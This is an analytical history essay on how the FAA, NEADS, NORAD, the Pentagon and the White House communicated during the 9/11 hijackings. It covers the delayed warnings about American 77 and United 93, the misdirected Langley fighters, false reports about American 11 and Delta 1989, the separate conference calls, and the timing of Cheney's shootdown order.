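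NEADS learned by chance that American 77 was missing. After receiving a false report that American 11 was still flying toward Washington, its staff called the FAA's Washington Center at 9:34 to ask about that plane. A manager there mentioned that "we also lost American 77" but did not call it a hijacking or say where it was.

Two minutes later Boston Center told NEADS about an unidentified aircraft six miles from the White House. NEADS called Washington Center again, and at 9:39, just after the Pentagon was hit, staff there said they knew nothing about the plane. The monograph infers that Boston had heard of it from FAA headquarters. If so, a sighting near Washington reached NEADS in upstate New York through a center in New Hampshire, bypassing the center responsible for Washington's airspace.

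Jones's warning time of 3 minutes and 46 seconds overstates how long NEADS had to react, because at 9:34 NEADS had only a flight number and did not know the plane's position. At 9:36 it had the position of an approaching plane, but no flight number for it. The Commission says NEADS had one or two minutes at most to react to that plane.

### United 93: a decision that headquarters did not make

The FAA recognized the hijacking of United 93 faster than the other three. At 9:28 John Werth, the Cleveland Center controller handling the flight, heard sounds of a struggle on his frequency. The plane dropped about 700 feet. Werth called the plane repeatedly and asked other pilots what they had heard. At 9:32 a voice announced a bomb on board. Werth understood the words but answered that the message was unreadable, and he reported the message to his supervisor.

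The FAA also passed reports up its own chain quickly. At about 9:25, headquarters told Herndon to have every center report lost aircraft and unusual radio messages directly, and Herndon sent the request at about 9:31. Cleveland responded with the news about United 93, according to *8.1 FAA Awareness*, the monograph's chapter on the flight. Headquarters knew about United 93 by 9:34, six minutes after the attack began and 29 minutes before the crash.

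At about 9:36, Cleveland Center asked Herndon whether anyone had requested fighters for United 93, and offered to call a nearby military base itself. Herndon answered that the decision belonged to much more senior officials, who were already dealing with it. Cleveland waited, and did not call NEADS about the flight until 10:07. Boston Center, by contrast, had called the military about American 11 without asking Herndon or headquarters for permission.

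Herndon told headquarters at 9:41 that United 93 had reversed course, and at 9:46 that it was 29 minutes from Washington. At 9:49 the person on the line at headquarters said colleagues were pulling someone away to talk about the flight. Herndon asked whether they wanted to think about scrambling aircraft, and the person replied, "Oh, God, I don't know." Herndon said somebody would have to decide, probably within ten minutes. The person at headquarters answered that "everybody just left the room."

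A note that Farmer added to the monograph in 2011 suggests that the managers may have left to join a conference run from the White House. At 9:53 headquarters told Herndon that the deputy director for air traffic services was discussing fighters with Belger, but no request followed. United 93 crashed at 10:03:11. At 10:07 Cleveland's military liaison, unaware of the crash, gave NEADS the plane's last known position. At 10:15 NEADS staff called Washington Center to warn controllers about the plane and learned that it had crashed.

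FAA headquarters was discussing whether to launch fighters. Telling NEADS that hijackers had United 93 was a much smaller step, and the written procedure does not appear to have forbidden it. But the procedure treated contact with the military as a request for an escort, so headquarters did not pass on the information while the decision about fighters was pending. If told, NEADS could have asked its own commanders for fighters, as it had after Boston's call.

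Cleveland had at least one more chance to tell NEADS about United 93. After 9:41, NEADS warned the center to watch Delta 1989, an airliner that Boston Center wrongly suspected of being hijacked. Cleveland's controllers had earlier moved Delta 1989 out of United 93's way and were now following United 93 on primary radar, but the center still did not tell NEADS about it. The staff may have assumed that headquarters had already told the military, since Herndon had said that people at headquarters were working on the question.

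Farmer's book *The Ground Truth*, quoted on the page *9/11/2001*, calls this silence "quite simply, the greatest institutional failure on 9/11." That is a very broad claim for a day when so much else went wrong, including airport security, but it holds up well as a comparison among the four notifications. The controller had recognized the hijacking and could follow the plane, and headquarters had nearly half an hour to make one telephone call.

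### What the FAA ordered without the military

The same people acted quickly when they could make a decision themselves. Boston Center stopped departures in its area within minutes of the second crash, and New York Center closed its airspace at 9:05. Shortly before 9:25, a manager at Herndon asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop, which would stop all planes from taking off. While the executives discussed it, Ben Sliney, Herndon's national operations manager, ordered one, believing he had the authority. He told the Commission that he expected more attacks, that the FAA could not find American 77, and that there were reports of other hijackings.

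At 9:42 staff at Herndon learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Sliney then ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, an order nobody had given before. Controllers brought down about 4,500 commercial and private aircraft without an accident.

Herndon asked headquarters about both the ground stop and fighters for United 93, and executives there began to discuss each question. Sliney ended the first discussion by ordering the ground stop himself, but nobody at Herndon took it upon themselves to request fighters. Sliney's orders used the FAA's own controllers, whereas the procedure reserved requests to the military for a coordinator at headquarters. That probably mattered more than novelty, which cannot fully explain the difference because the order to land was as new as anything the FAA faced that morning. A mistaken ground stop would also have caused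 little beyond delays and financial losses, while sending armed jets after an airliner may have seemed much more dangerous.

After the second crash, Boston Center's controllers began warning pilots in their airspace to secure their cockpits. At 9:07 and again at about 9:15, Boston's managers asked Herndon to spread the warning more widely. The Commission found no evidence that Herndon did. One manager there explained that the FAA would normally inform the airlines and let them decide what to tell their pilots. The Commission thought managers who gave such answers did not sufficiently appreciate the FAA's own responsibility for safety and security.

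United dispatcher Ed Ballinger began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. He had 16 flights to warn, and his message reached United 93 at 9:24. The captain, Jason Dahl, replied at 9:26, asking him to confirm it. The hijackers attacked two minutes later. A prompt national alert after Boston's first request could have given Dahl's crew nearly twenty minutes to prepare, although nobody can know whether they would have kept the hijackers out.

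### How far the staff were to blame

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the events did not discredit the operational staff at NEADS or the FAA's facilities. It praised controllers and managers for recommending a national alert, stopping local traffic and landing every plane. It mainly criticized the FAA's upper management. The FAA defended its employees' work under great pressure and attributed the communication problems partly to the unprecedented nature of the attacks, according to *FAA Responds to 9/11 Report* from the aviation news site AVweb. When a later staff report described the agency's communications as in disarray, spokeswoman Laura Brown said that failures by other agencies had also contributed, according to AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem*.

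The Commission's judgment seems right about the controllers. Zalewski and Werth recognized a hijacking soon after they had good evidence of one. Bottiglia missed a code change for four minutes while he searched for another hijacked plane, and Thomas had no echo on his screen when he first looked for American 77. None of them could order fighters, but all told colleagues or supervisors what they had seen.

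The verdict on operational staff is too generous to some of the managers. By the Commission's own account, managers at Indianapolis did not enlist the rest of their center in the search for American 77, and Herndon did not ask all the surrounding centers to join it. Herndon heard New York's request for military help at 9:01, and it told Cleveland to wait at 9:36. These managers were dealing with a great deal at once, and the procedure did not make them responsible for calling the Pentagon, but Boston Center's managers worked under the same rules and called the military anyway.

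The delay at FAA headquarters is the hardest to defend. At 8:32 its staff were dealing with one hijacking, and past experience suggested that the plane would land somewhere. But by 9:49 three airliners had hit their targets, and Herndon had told headquarters at 9:48 that United 93 was on course for Washington.

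## Where the fighters went and the false reports they followed

NEADS launched five fighters during the attack, all to find American 11, which had crashed before any of them took off. The table compares the two launches. Most of the times are from the 9/11 Commission, but the arrival over Washington is from Jones.

| | Otis | Langley |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Two F-15s | Three F-16s, one armed only with a gun |
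| Battle stations | 8:41 | 9:09 |
| Launch order | 8:46 | 9:24 |
| Airborne | 8:53 | 9:30 |
| Reported position of American 11 | Near New York City | Heading for Washington |
| Arrival | New York, 9:25 | Washington, about 10:00 |

Crews at both bases were airborne within about seven minutes of the order. They lost far more time afterwards because nobody could tell them where to go.

### Otis: a launch without a target

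Marr put the Otis fighters on battle stations, and the pilots strapped into their jets and waited. Jones reports that Marr later estimated this saved about three minutes.

He then called Arnold in Florida for permission to launch. Both men knew that the government treated hijacking as a law enforcement matter and that the request was supposed to go up to the secretary of defense. Arnold recalled telling Marr to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later", according to the 9/11 Commission. Arnold then called NORAD headquarters, where an operations officer agreed and said NORAD would ask the Pentagon for the clearances. NEADS gave the launch order at 8:45:54, eight minutes after Boston Center's call. The eleven handoffs in the written procedure would almost certainly have taken longer.

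Arnold let the fighters scramble before approval came, but he had no location to send them to. The officer directing the fighters said, "I don't know where I'm scrambling these guys to." American 11 hit the North Tower less than a minute after the order. NEADS technicians kept searching their scopes for its radar return until shortly after 8:50, when they heard that a plane had struck the World Trade Center.

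Arnold and Marr had agreed to send the fighters toward Whiskey 105, a block of military airspace over the Atlantic that stretches from south of Martha's Vineyard almost to New York City. As Arnold remembered the plan, the pilots were to stay over the water until they heard more, while Marr remembered that Nasypany, on the operations floor, was free to send them straight to New York. Nasypany at first pointed them toward the city. But about three minutes after takeoff, Boston Center told the lead pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Duffy, that American 11 had hit the World Trade Center. Duffy asked NEADS what to do and was told that "the mission is holding." Nasypany sent the jets to the military airspace, where they would be clear of New York's heavy air traffic.

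After the second crash, Nasypany wanted the fighters over Manhattan in case more hijacked planes were coming. The fighters circled off Long Island from 9:09 to 9:13 while the FAA cleared a path, then flew the remaining 115 miles to the city. In *9-11: Chaos Theory*, Kara argues that each decision behind this route was logical at the time. That seems fair for the period before 9:03, when the fighters had no target and NEADS did not know about United 175. The ten minutes between the second crash and the turn toward Manhattan are harder to defend, although clearing the airspace took some of that time.

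Duffy and the other Otis pilot, Major Daniel Nash, patrolled New York for several hours, taking turns to refuel. Duffy estimated that they intercepted fifty or more aircraft, including police, news and Army helicopters.

### Why the Langley fighters waited

Nasypany had also wanted to send the Langley fighters to New York after the second crash. Officers in the NEADS command room refused and put them on battle stations instead. Marr had four armed fighters to defend about a quarter of the country. Two were already burning fuel off Long Island, and his staff were still arranging a tanker to refuel them. He feared that if he launched the other two immediately, "they'd all run out of gas at the same time."

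Kara calls this a prudent decision given what Marr knew. He also thinks it came at NEADS's only opportunity that morning to respond to American 77. Indianapolis Center was reporting the flight lost at about 9:10, and around the same time a radar that fed NEADS picked up its echo again. The technicians, who were watching the airspace around New York and Boston, did not notice.

Marr's reason for holding the jets back no longer applied at 9:21, when Scoggins, at Boston Center, told NEADS that American 11 was still in the air and on its way to Washington, and that another aircraft had evidently hit the tower. Scoggins had been listening to a conference call run by FAA headquarters.

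Nasypany at first wanted to launch the Langley fighters and send the Otis pair to chase American 11, as the tapes record. Marr rejected the chase, which would have left New York unprotected. NEADS decided instead to put the Langley jets near Baltimore, between Washington and the airliner supposedly approaching from the north. NORAD officers later gave other reasons for the launch, but the tapes leave little doubt that the jets were launched because of the report that American 11 was heading for Washington.

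An officer in the command room asked Langley for a third pilot, which had never happened before. Captain Craig Borgstrom, who was supervising the unit's flying that day, took a spare F-16 that had a gun but no missiles.

### East over the ocean

The Langley fighters were supposed to fly north but flew east over the Atlantic because of an incomplete order, a standard form and a misunderstanding on the radio. The monograph's chapter on American 77, *6.1 FAA Awareness*, reconstructs how this happened.

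The launch order gave a heading of 010, slightly east of north, and an altitude of 29,000 feet. Such orders normally included the target's location and distance, but NEADS had neither. Langley's control tower had to file a flight plan before the jets could leave, and it used the usual one, "090 for 60", which meant due east for 60 miles and was designed to get fighters away from the base quickly. The tower staff assumed that NEADS or the FAA would redirect the pilots once they were up.

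The lead pilot, Major Dean Eckmann, therefore had two conflicting directions. When an FAA controller in Norfolk asked which way he wanted to go, they discussed it and chose the flight plan, which both assumed was newer than the launch order and had replaced it. When Kara later played him the recording, Eckmann said, "There was an opportunity missed."

It is hard to blame any one person for this. The order was valid but incomplete, the flight plan was routine, and the controller did ask. But if the order had named Baltimore or Washington, Eckmann would have known at once that east was wrong.

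NEADS noticed the error within a few minutes, and at about 9:34 its staff asked a Navy controller to turn the jets toward Baltimore. Two minutes later, Boston Center reported the unidentified aircraft near the White House, and Nasypany took control of the airspace from the FAA to clear a direct path to Washington. He then found that the fighters were still over the ocean. "I don't care how many windows you break," he said, meaning they should fly faster than sound.

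When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the Langley fighters were about 150 miles away. Their base is about 130 miles from Washington, so after almost eight minutes in the air they were farther from the capital than when they took off.

For several minutes on the trip back, NEADS could not talk to Eckmann directly and had to relay messages through another aircraft. Someone also swapped two digits in a coordinate, which sent the fighters south. They reached Washington at about 10:00. NEADS had learned of the Pentagon attack from CNN at 9:49.

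### How a crashed plane stayed in the air

More than half an hour after American 11 was destroyed, Scoggins passed on the report that it was still flying. The mistake was possible because nobody at the FAA had been able to match the missing flight to the wreckage.

Once the hijackers switched off the transponder, American 11 appeared on radar as an unidentified echo that controllers had to label by hand. When the echo vanished near Manhattan, it could have meant a crash, a landing, a radar fault or a plane flying too low for radar to detect. Jones found that some controllers thought the plane had landed at Kennedy airport and some suspected the radar. Bottiglia, at New York Center, kept looking for a plane heading south at low altitude. A working transponder would have shown the flight descending toward the height of the towers, which would probably have settled the question.

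Early descriptions of the crash added to the doubt about which plane had hit the North Tower. One pilot relayed reports of a commuter plane by radio, and Boston Center told NEADS that it was possibly a 737, although American 11 was a much larger 767. By about 8:56 the FAA was telling NEADS that it could not confirm which plane it was. American Airlines' headquarters knew by 9:16 that it was American 11, but five minutes later people on the FAA's conference call evidently did not.

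The 9/11 Commission could not find out who first said that American 11 was heading for Washington. A senior official at FAA headquarters remembered passing the report on but did not know where it came from. Kara and Farmer suspect that somebody confused it with a report from the FAA's Great Lakes region that American 77 was lost, though Kara calls this an intuition in *9-11: Transponders and Ghosts*. The timing fits this theory poorly, because the region did not tell FAA headquarters about American 77 until 9:24, three minutes after Scoggins's call.

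The 9:16 call in which American Airlines told Herndon that American 77 was lost may better explain the mix-up, because Herndon had been asking about American 11. Anyone who half heard the exchange or repeated it carelessly could easily have concluded that American 11 was the missing plane. But this would not explain why people thought American 11 was flying to Washington, and no known recording shows the mix-up happening.

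Kara did find one way the FAA's own equipment could have prolonged the error. When American 11 turned south, controllers created a new entry for it in the national traffic display, but nobody removed the old one, so the display kept showing the flight moving along its original route to Los Angeles. Just before 9:29, Herndon asked Cleveland Center whether it had American 11 on radar, because the plane appeared to be entering Cleveland's airspace. Cleveland looked and found nothing. The false track was heading west, so it probably was not the source of the Washington report, but it could have convinced someone who checked the display that American 11 was still airborne.

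The false report helped by accident. NEADS launched the Langley fighters because of it, and learned that American 77 was missing during a telephone call it prompted. Without the report, Marr would presumably have kept the jets on battle stations until the warning at 9:36. But it also left NEADS searching for a plane that did not exist while American 77 approached Washington from the west.

### Delta 1989: a reasonable guess about the wrong plane

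After the false report about American 11, which came from missing information, NEADS received another that came from an inference. After the second crash, managers at Boston Center noticed that both hijacked planes were Boeing 767s that had left Boston's Logan airport on transcontinental flights, and they remembered the hijacker's words about "some planes". Delta 1989 was another 767 that had left Logan within minutes of the others with a full load of fuel. At 9:41 Boston Center told NEADS that hijackers might have taken it too.

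The guess was sensible, but it rested on two cases. A search for planes that fit Boston's pattern would have missed American 77 and United 93, which were both Boeing 757s and had left from Dulles and Newark.

There was also good evidence against the guess that Delta 1989 had been hijacked. Its transponder was working, its crew was talking to controllers, and it had changed course because controllers told it to. NEADS never lost track of it. Because the plane was broadcasting its identity, NEADS staff could easily follow their hijacking checklist, which required them to give the flight a special tracking label and send its position to NORAD headquarters. They did both. According to Jones, they did neither for any of the four hijacked planes.

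With all his alert fighters committed, Nasypany began calling bases that had no air defense duty. Selfridge, in Michigan, offered two F-16s that were already flying a training mission and had used up their ammunition. Toledo promised two more, which took off at 10:17. He also arranged for jets from Fargo, North Dakota, through the neighboring air defense sector.

Shortly before 10:00, Cleveland Center told NEADS that nobody had hijacked Delta 1989 and that it was landing in Cleveland as a precaution. When the center's military liaison called about United 93 at 10:07, after it had crashed, he asked whether the fighters meant for Delta 1989 could go to that flight instead.

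The suspicion about Delta 1989 occupied the air defenders for most of the last twenty minutes of the attack and led them to look for fighters to meet an airliner that was in no danger. It probably did not deprive NEADS of a chance to intercept United 93, because the FAA had told NEADS nothing about that flight. Within minutes, a Canadian NORAD unit raised another false alarm, reporting that hijackers might be flying an airliner from Montreal toward Washington.

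### What the pilots knew

Before the Otis pilots took off, Duffy's squadron commander told him that hijackers had taken a 767 bound from Boston to California. Nash, who was due to lead, knew only that there was a possible hijacking. He gave Duffy the lead because Duffy knew more and had flown behind a hijacked Lufthansa airliner in 1993.

The Langley pilots knew much less. Borgstrom recalled that they had "no mission on takeoff." According to the Commission, they understood that they were to turn aircraft away, but nobody told them that the threat came from hijacked airliners. Eckmann told the Commission that he "reverted to the Russian threat," which NORAD had trained for, and thought of a cruise missile fired from the sea. When he saw the Pentagon burning, he assumed that an enemy had "snuck one by us."

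That assumption may also help explain why flying out over the Atlantic did not seem odd to him, although the recording from Norfolk shows only that he was trying to follow his instructions. A few minutes after the fighters reached Washington, NEADS asked Eckmann whether he could see smoke coming from the Pentagon, and he said he could.

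## Conference calls that left out the people who knew

While the fighters followed false reports, the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each opened a multiagency conference call, by telephone or video, between about 9:20 and 9:30. The 9/11 Commission found that none of the three did much to coordinate the response, because before 10:00 none included the right officials from both the FAA and the Defense Department.

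| | FAA hijacking call | White House video conference | Pentagon call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | About 9:20 | 9:25 | 9:29, then again at 9:37 as an "air threat" conference |
| Run by | Security staff at FAA headquarters | Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism adviser to the president | Captain Charles Leidig, the senior watch officer at the NMCC |
| Missing | The military, most of the time | Anyone managing the military's response, for at least the first hour | The FAA, until 10:17 |

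The times for the Pentagon call are accurate to within about three minutes. Leidig taped it on a cassette recorder on his desk, and the Pentagon's later transcript had no times. Kara's *9/11: Air Threat Conference Call* explains that Dana Hyde, a colleague on the Commission's staff, worked out the times by matching events on the tape to other records.

### The FAA's call and the missing liaison

At the 9/11 Commission's hearing of June 17, 2004, Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, described the conference call the FAA had long used during hijackings. The hijack coordinator kept a line open so that the Pentagon, the FBI, the Secret Service and probably the airlines could hear the same news at once. On September 11, the FAA added the NMCC to this call at about 9:20, 17 minutes after the second crash.

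The NMCC officer who took part in the FAA's conference call told the Commission that the center monitored it only periodically, because the information was sporadic and of little value and the center had other important tasks. The FAA manager who ran the call also remembered the military taking part only briefly before American 77 hit the Pentagon. Both said the call played no role in coordinating the response.

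Belger did not know this at the time. He had lived through dozens of hijackings in thirty years at the FAA, and the NMCC had always been on the line, so he did not ask whether it was there until later in the morning. Sliney made a similar assumption at Herndon, which had its own military liaison staff. He did not distinguish between military offices, testifying that "if you tell the military you've told the military," and he understood that the FAA had promptly reported every hijacking to the military.

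Zinser (2006), the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, found in *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral* that the FAA had given the Commission a false account of when the Air Force's liaison to the FAA joined its call. The FAA stated in writing in May 2003 that the liaison had joined "immediately" after the first crash, at 8:46, and had established contact with NORAD. That would have put an Air Force officer on the call some fifty minutes before American 77 reached the Pentagon. She actually joined only after the Pentagon crash at 9:37. She had been on her way to work when American 11 hit the North Tower. She reached the building five or ten minutes later, watched the news with colleagues in her office, and went up to the tenth floor "right after the airplane hit the Pentagon."

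Three FAA executives learned of the error from the liaison within months, and none of them told the Commission. Two said they had expected her to correct it in her interview with the Commission's staff, but she said nobody had discussed this with her. Zinser found no evidence that FAA officials had lied, but concluded that the executives had an obligation to correct the record themselves. The finding relies heavily on the liaison's memory, because the FAA did not record its operations center's telephone lines in 2001. Her account is still credible, since it does not make her look good.

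### The White House video conference

Clarke ran the video conference from the White House Situation Room. It linked the FAA, the CIA, the FBI, the White House's underground shelter, and the departments of Defense, State and Justice. According to logs, it began at 9:25, but the FAA and the CIA did not join until 9:40. The Commission doubted that it was fully under way before the Pentagon crash. The first topic was the physical security of the president, the White House and federal agencies. The Commission found no evidence that any participant had known that American 77 was heading for Washington.

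The FAA officials whom the military needed to hear from were part of the conference from 9:40. Garvey, Belger and other senior FAA staff took part at various times, and FAA headquarters had known about United 93 since 9:34. The Commission could not establish who represented the Defense Department, but it did establish that nobody managing the military's response took part in the first hour.

One reason was that the video link did not reach the part of the NMCC where Leidig's team was working, according to the 9/11 Commission's endnotes. When Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, and Myers, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later joined the video conference, they had to join from elsewhere in the Pentagon and could not guide the team in the NMCC. The conference may also have drawn managers away at the FAA, if Farmer is right that they left the room to join it at 9:49 while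 Herndon was asking about fighters for United 93.

At 10:03 participants in the conference heard that more aircraft were missing, "2 possibly 3 aloft", and that fighters were over Washington. They discussed when pilots might shoot, but the White House was soon passing orders to the Pentagon by more direct routes.

### What the Pentagon's call knew

In an emergency, the NMCC was supposed to bring the relevant people together. It had two kinds of secure conference for this, an "event" conference to gather information and a "threat" conference if the situation got worse. The Commission noted that the NMCC had no preset conference for a terrorist attack inside the United States. Leidig believed this was terrorism as soon as the second plane hit, and he called an event conference, which began 26 minutes after that crash.

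The conference opened with a summary that two aircraft had hit the World Trade Center, hijackers had taken American 11, and fighters had launched from Otis. Someone asked the FAA for an update and got no answer, because nobody had added the FAA to the call. About a minute later, Leidig said it had been confirmed that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington. NORAD agreed, but it was repeating the same mistaken FAA report rather than confirming it independently.

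The call ended at about 9:34 and resumed three minutes later as an air threat conference, which lasted more than eight hours. At 9:39 Leidig, whose building was now on fire, said that an air attack on North America might be in progress and asked NORAD for the situation. NORAD had conflicting reports, the latest about a possibly hijacked plane that had taken off from Kennedy airport for Washington. There was no such plane, and Kara suspects that the report was a garbled version of the one about American 11. At 9:44 NORAD added Delta 1989 to the possible hijackings.

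Four minutes later, someone in the White House shelter asked whether there were signs of another hijacking. Leidig mentioned the Delta flight and said it would be the fourth. By Kara's reading, he was counting American 11, United 175, the imaginary flight from Kennedy and Delta 1989. That list left out two of the four planes that had actually been hijacked: American 77, which had hit the Pentagon ten minutes before, and United 93, which was still in the air.

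The conference did produce some decisions. At 9:49 Eberhart ordered all of NORAD's air defense fighters to battle stations, fully armed. Ten minutes later the White House used the call to request fighters over Washington and an escort for the president's plane. But NORAD's representative didn't have current information about its forces. At 9:58 he promised to report when fighters would reach the White House, as the Langley jets were arriving over the city.

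At 9:46 the staff on the call were still trying to find Rumsfeld, who had gone outside to help the injured, and Myers, who had been on Capitol Hill. Myers joined shortly before 10:00 and Rumsfeld shortly before 10:30.

### Why the FAA could not get on the line

The FAA was absent for the first 48 minutes of the Pentagon's call, from 9:29 to 10:17. The call ran on a classified circuit so that the country's most senior leaders could speak freely, and anyone joining needed a compatible secure telephone and a clearance. The Commission reported that operators "worked feverishly" to add the FAA but had equipment problems and trouble finding secure numbers.

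Witnesses disagreed about the equipment. Leidig told the Commission he understood that the FAA's secure telephone and the NMCC's were not fully compatible, which made the FAA drop out. Commissioner John Lehman said that the FAA administrator had an older model than everyone else. Belger answered that the FAA had the latest equipment beside its operations center, and that he did not know whom the NMCC had tried to call. Both sides could be right if a suitable telephone was in the building but the operators were dialing other numbers.

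Leidig also recalled that the FAA was on the call intermittently. The tape is better evidence than his memory. According to the Commission's staff, it shows NORAD asking three times before 10:03 whether the FAA was on the call.

The FAA was also trying to reach the NMCC. At 9:34 Steve Culbertson, an FAA representative, asked to use a lieutenant colonel's office and secure telephone to do so, according to Kara's *What's New Archive 2011*. At 10:17 a mid-grade employee joined the call from the Central Altitude Reservation Facility, an office at Herndon that had nothing to do with hijackings but was the only place anyone found with the necessary clearance.

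The FAA representative on the call could not help because he had no experience of hijackings, no access to the people making decisions, and none of the information senior FAA officials had. Commissioner Bob Kerrey demanded to know who had put him on the telephone, and Belger said he had no idea. Probably nobody really chose him. He was found in a search for someone with a security clearance and the right telephone.

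Secrecy made sense for a call that the president might join, but the FAA's most urgent information was not secret. Controllers and managers were discussing United 93's position on ordinary lines. Lehman asked why nobody at the NMCC had picked up a cell phone. Leidig replied that his staff did open an ordinary line to the FAA's operations center. But NORAD could hear information from that line only if someone repeated it on the conference, and the NMCC does not seem to have learned about United 93 from it.

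Eberhart doubted that having the FAA on the conference would have made a difference, because he did not think the FAA's regions had passed the information up to headquarters, he testified. He was wrong about United 93, since Herndon had been updating FAA executives since 9:34. Leidig's view that news from the FAA would have gone straight to NORAD is more convincing, provided the FAA had sent someone from its operations center. But the NMCC had been connected to the FAA's own call since 9:20 and had paid it little attention, so a connection alone would not have been enough.

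### How news of United 93 reached the Pentagon

The Secret Service was much better informed than the military because its agents had direct lines to the FAA. Shortly after the second crash, a senior agent who coordinated the president's movements opened a line to his counterpart at the FAA, who soon told him that more planes were unaccounted for. The agent asked someone to tell the Secret Service's operations center, but the Commission found that the warning never reached the agents guarding Vice President Dick Cheney.

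A hotline from Reagan National Airport to the Secret Service worked better. At 9:33 the tower supervisor used it to tell the Service's operations center that an aircraft was "coming at you and not talking with us." The aircraft was American 77. The officer who took the call was about to sound the alarm when the tower told him that the plane had turned away. It then began to circle back, and just before 9:36 the Secret Service ordered agents to take Cheney to the shelter. NEADS got its first report of the approaching plane, from Boston Center, at about the same time.

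News of United 93 took a longer route:

| Time | Who learned of the hijacking | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 9:34 | FAA headquarters | Herndon |
| By 10:02 | Secret Service | The FAA |
| 10:02 | White House shelter | Secret Service |
| About 10:03 | NMCC | The White House |
| 10:07 | NEADS | Cleveland Center |

News of United 93's hijacking took about half an hour to get from FAA headquarters to the NMCC, and arrived at almost the moment the plane crashed. NORAD still seemed unaware of it. At 10:07 NORAD's representative on the air threat conference said in response to questions that NORAD had "no indication of a hijack heading to DC at this time." Cleveland Center was telling NEADS about the flight in that same minute.

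The information that arrived was also poor. The Secret Service and its FAA contact were following United 93 on a display that showed its projected path to Washington instead of where radar had last seen it, so the plane appeared to keep flying after it had crashed. At 10:08 Herndon told FAA headquarters about black smoke near the plane's last position and said the plane had probably hit the ground. Yet for several more minutes, aides in the shelter told Cheney that a hijacked plane was getting closer. The Secret Service's informal line was valuable because nobody needed permission to use it, but its accuracy depended on that one display.

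### "Competing venues"

Patrick Gardner, whom the Commission interviewed in 2004, recalled the Pentagon's conference and the White House's as "competing venues for command and control and decisionmaking." The FAA's leaders were on the White House video conference, while the military's commanders were on the Pentagon's conference. People in the shelter were on both, but the Commission found that in the first hour none of the information from the video conference was being passed to the NMCC.

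Lehman asked Myers who had been in charge, adding that the Commission had been "unable to find out who it was." Myers described the chain of command from the president down and said that Eberhart and Arnold had been at their posts. He explained who was in charge of the military, but not who was responsible for making sure it knew what the FAA knew.

The NMCC was supposed to assemble everyone who mattered in an emergency, but it controlled only its own conference. Zinser found that three FAA divisions shared responsibility for responding to a hijacking, with five separate procedures for getting information to the Defense Department. NORAD's senior commanders could have called their counterparts at FAA headquarters, but the Commission found no evidence that they did.

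Each agency roughly followed its own routine, opening a call and expecting the others to join. The extra calls may have done harm by making it easier to assume that someone else had passed the news along. Belger thought the NMCC was listening to the FAA's call, while the NMCC was struggling to get the FAA to join its own.

A recording from 10:35, half an hour after the last crash, shows that the FAA was still not talking to NORAD or the NMCC, and that the task of connecting them had fallen to a small office off the main floor at Herndon. An NMCC officer did listen to the FAA's conference call from time to time that morning, so Kara's conclusion that FAA headquarters never connected directly with NORAD or the NMCC is slightly too strong. But there is no sign that the officer learned anything on the call that helped the air defenders.

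## The shootdown order and why it did not reach the pilots

Cheney gave the order to shoot down United 93 at least seven minutes after the plane had crashed. The 9/11 Commission reports that between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide in the White House shelter told him the plane was 80 miles away and asked whether fighters could engage it. Cheney said yes "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing", according to his chief of staff, Lewis "Scooter" Libby. A few minutes later the aide returned, said the plane was 60 miles away, and asked again. Cheney again said yes.

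The Secret Service already had better information. According to its timeline, which appears in Kara's *Current News* (2024), the agency learned at 10:08 that two F-16s were over Washington and at 10:09 that United 93 might have crashed near Johnstown, Pennsylvania. Both entries come before Cheney's first order, but they don't show whether anyone told the people in the shelter.

Cheney told the Commission that he was acting on authority President George W. Bush had given him in an earlier telephone call. Investigators found no record of that call.

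### The missing call

Bush was visiting a school in Sarasota, Florida, that morning and took off in Air Force One at about 9:54. He and Cheney spoke in a series of calls rather than over an open line, and the line to the shelter kept cutting off. The table shows the calls closest to the order, as the Commission reconstructed them.

| Time | Where Cheney was | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
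| About 9:45 | Tunnel to the shelter | The attack on the Pentagon | Notes taken on Bush's side |
| Until about 9:55 | Tunnel to the shelter | Missing planes; whether Bush should return to Washington | Notes by Lynne Cheney, the vice president's wife |
| Shortly after 9:58 | Shelter conference room | Whether pilots could shoot | Recollections only |
| 10:18 | Shelter conference room | Confirmation of the order | White House switchboard log |

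Cheney said he made the third of these calls because the Air Force was setting up a combat air patrol, with fighters circling over Washington to protect it. He saw no use in a patrol unless the pilots knew whether they could shoot at a plane that refused to turn away. By Cheney's account, Bush agreed. Bush also remembered the conversation and said it had reminded him of his days as a fighter pilot.

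The Commission questioned Bush and Cheney together in the Oval Office on April 29, 2004. The White House insisted that nobody make a transcript, according to Vanity Fair (2004), but the Commission's executive director, Philip Zelikow, drafted a record that the government declassified in 2022. According to that record, *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* (Zelikow, 2004), the two men disagreed about when they had discussed shooting down planes. Bush thought they had discussed it while he was on Air Force One, on the tarmac or on the stairs up to the plane. Cheney said that their talk in the tunnel had been general and that the shootdown came up only once he was in the shelter.

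The two accounts could both be right if Cheney reached the shelter early, but the better evidence supports the 9/11 Commission's time of about 9:58. Cheney told the commissioners that he arrived at 9:40 or 9:45 and that two logs gave the time as 9:44. The shelter's own log gives the Commission's time, according to the Commission's endnotes. Lynne Cheney reached the White House at 9:52, according to the Secret Service's log, and found her husband in the tunnel. Her notes record that he was still on the telephone there at 9:55. Bush was in the air by 9:58, so he could not have been on the tarmac or the stairs when Cheney called from the shelter.

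The best support for an earlier call comes from Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, who sat next to Cheney. She remembered hearing him tell the president that the patrols were up and "they're going to want to know what to do", and then say "Yes sir." She placed this about five minutes after they entered the room. Cheney's military aide also believed Cheney had called Bush just after coming in, though he did not hear what they said. Rice's memory fits the events of those minutes, since the White House asked for a patrol at 9:59 and the Langley fighters arrived at about 10:00. The words she remembered would also have made little sense at 10:18, because Cheney had already told the aide twice by then that pilots could shoot.

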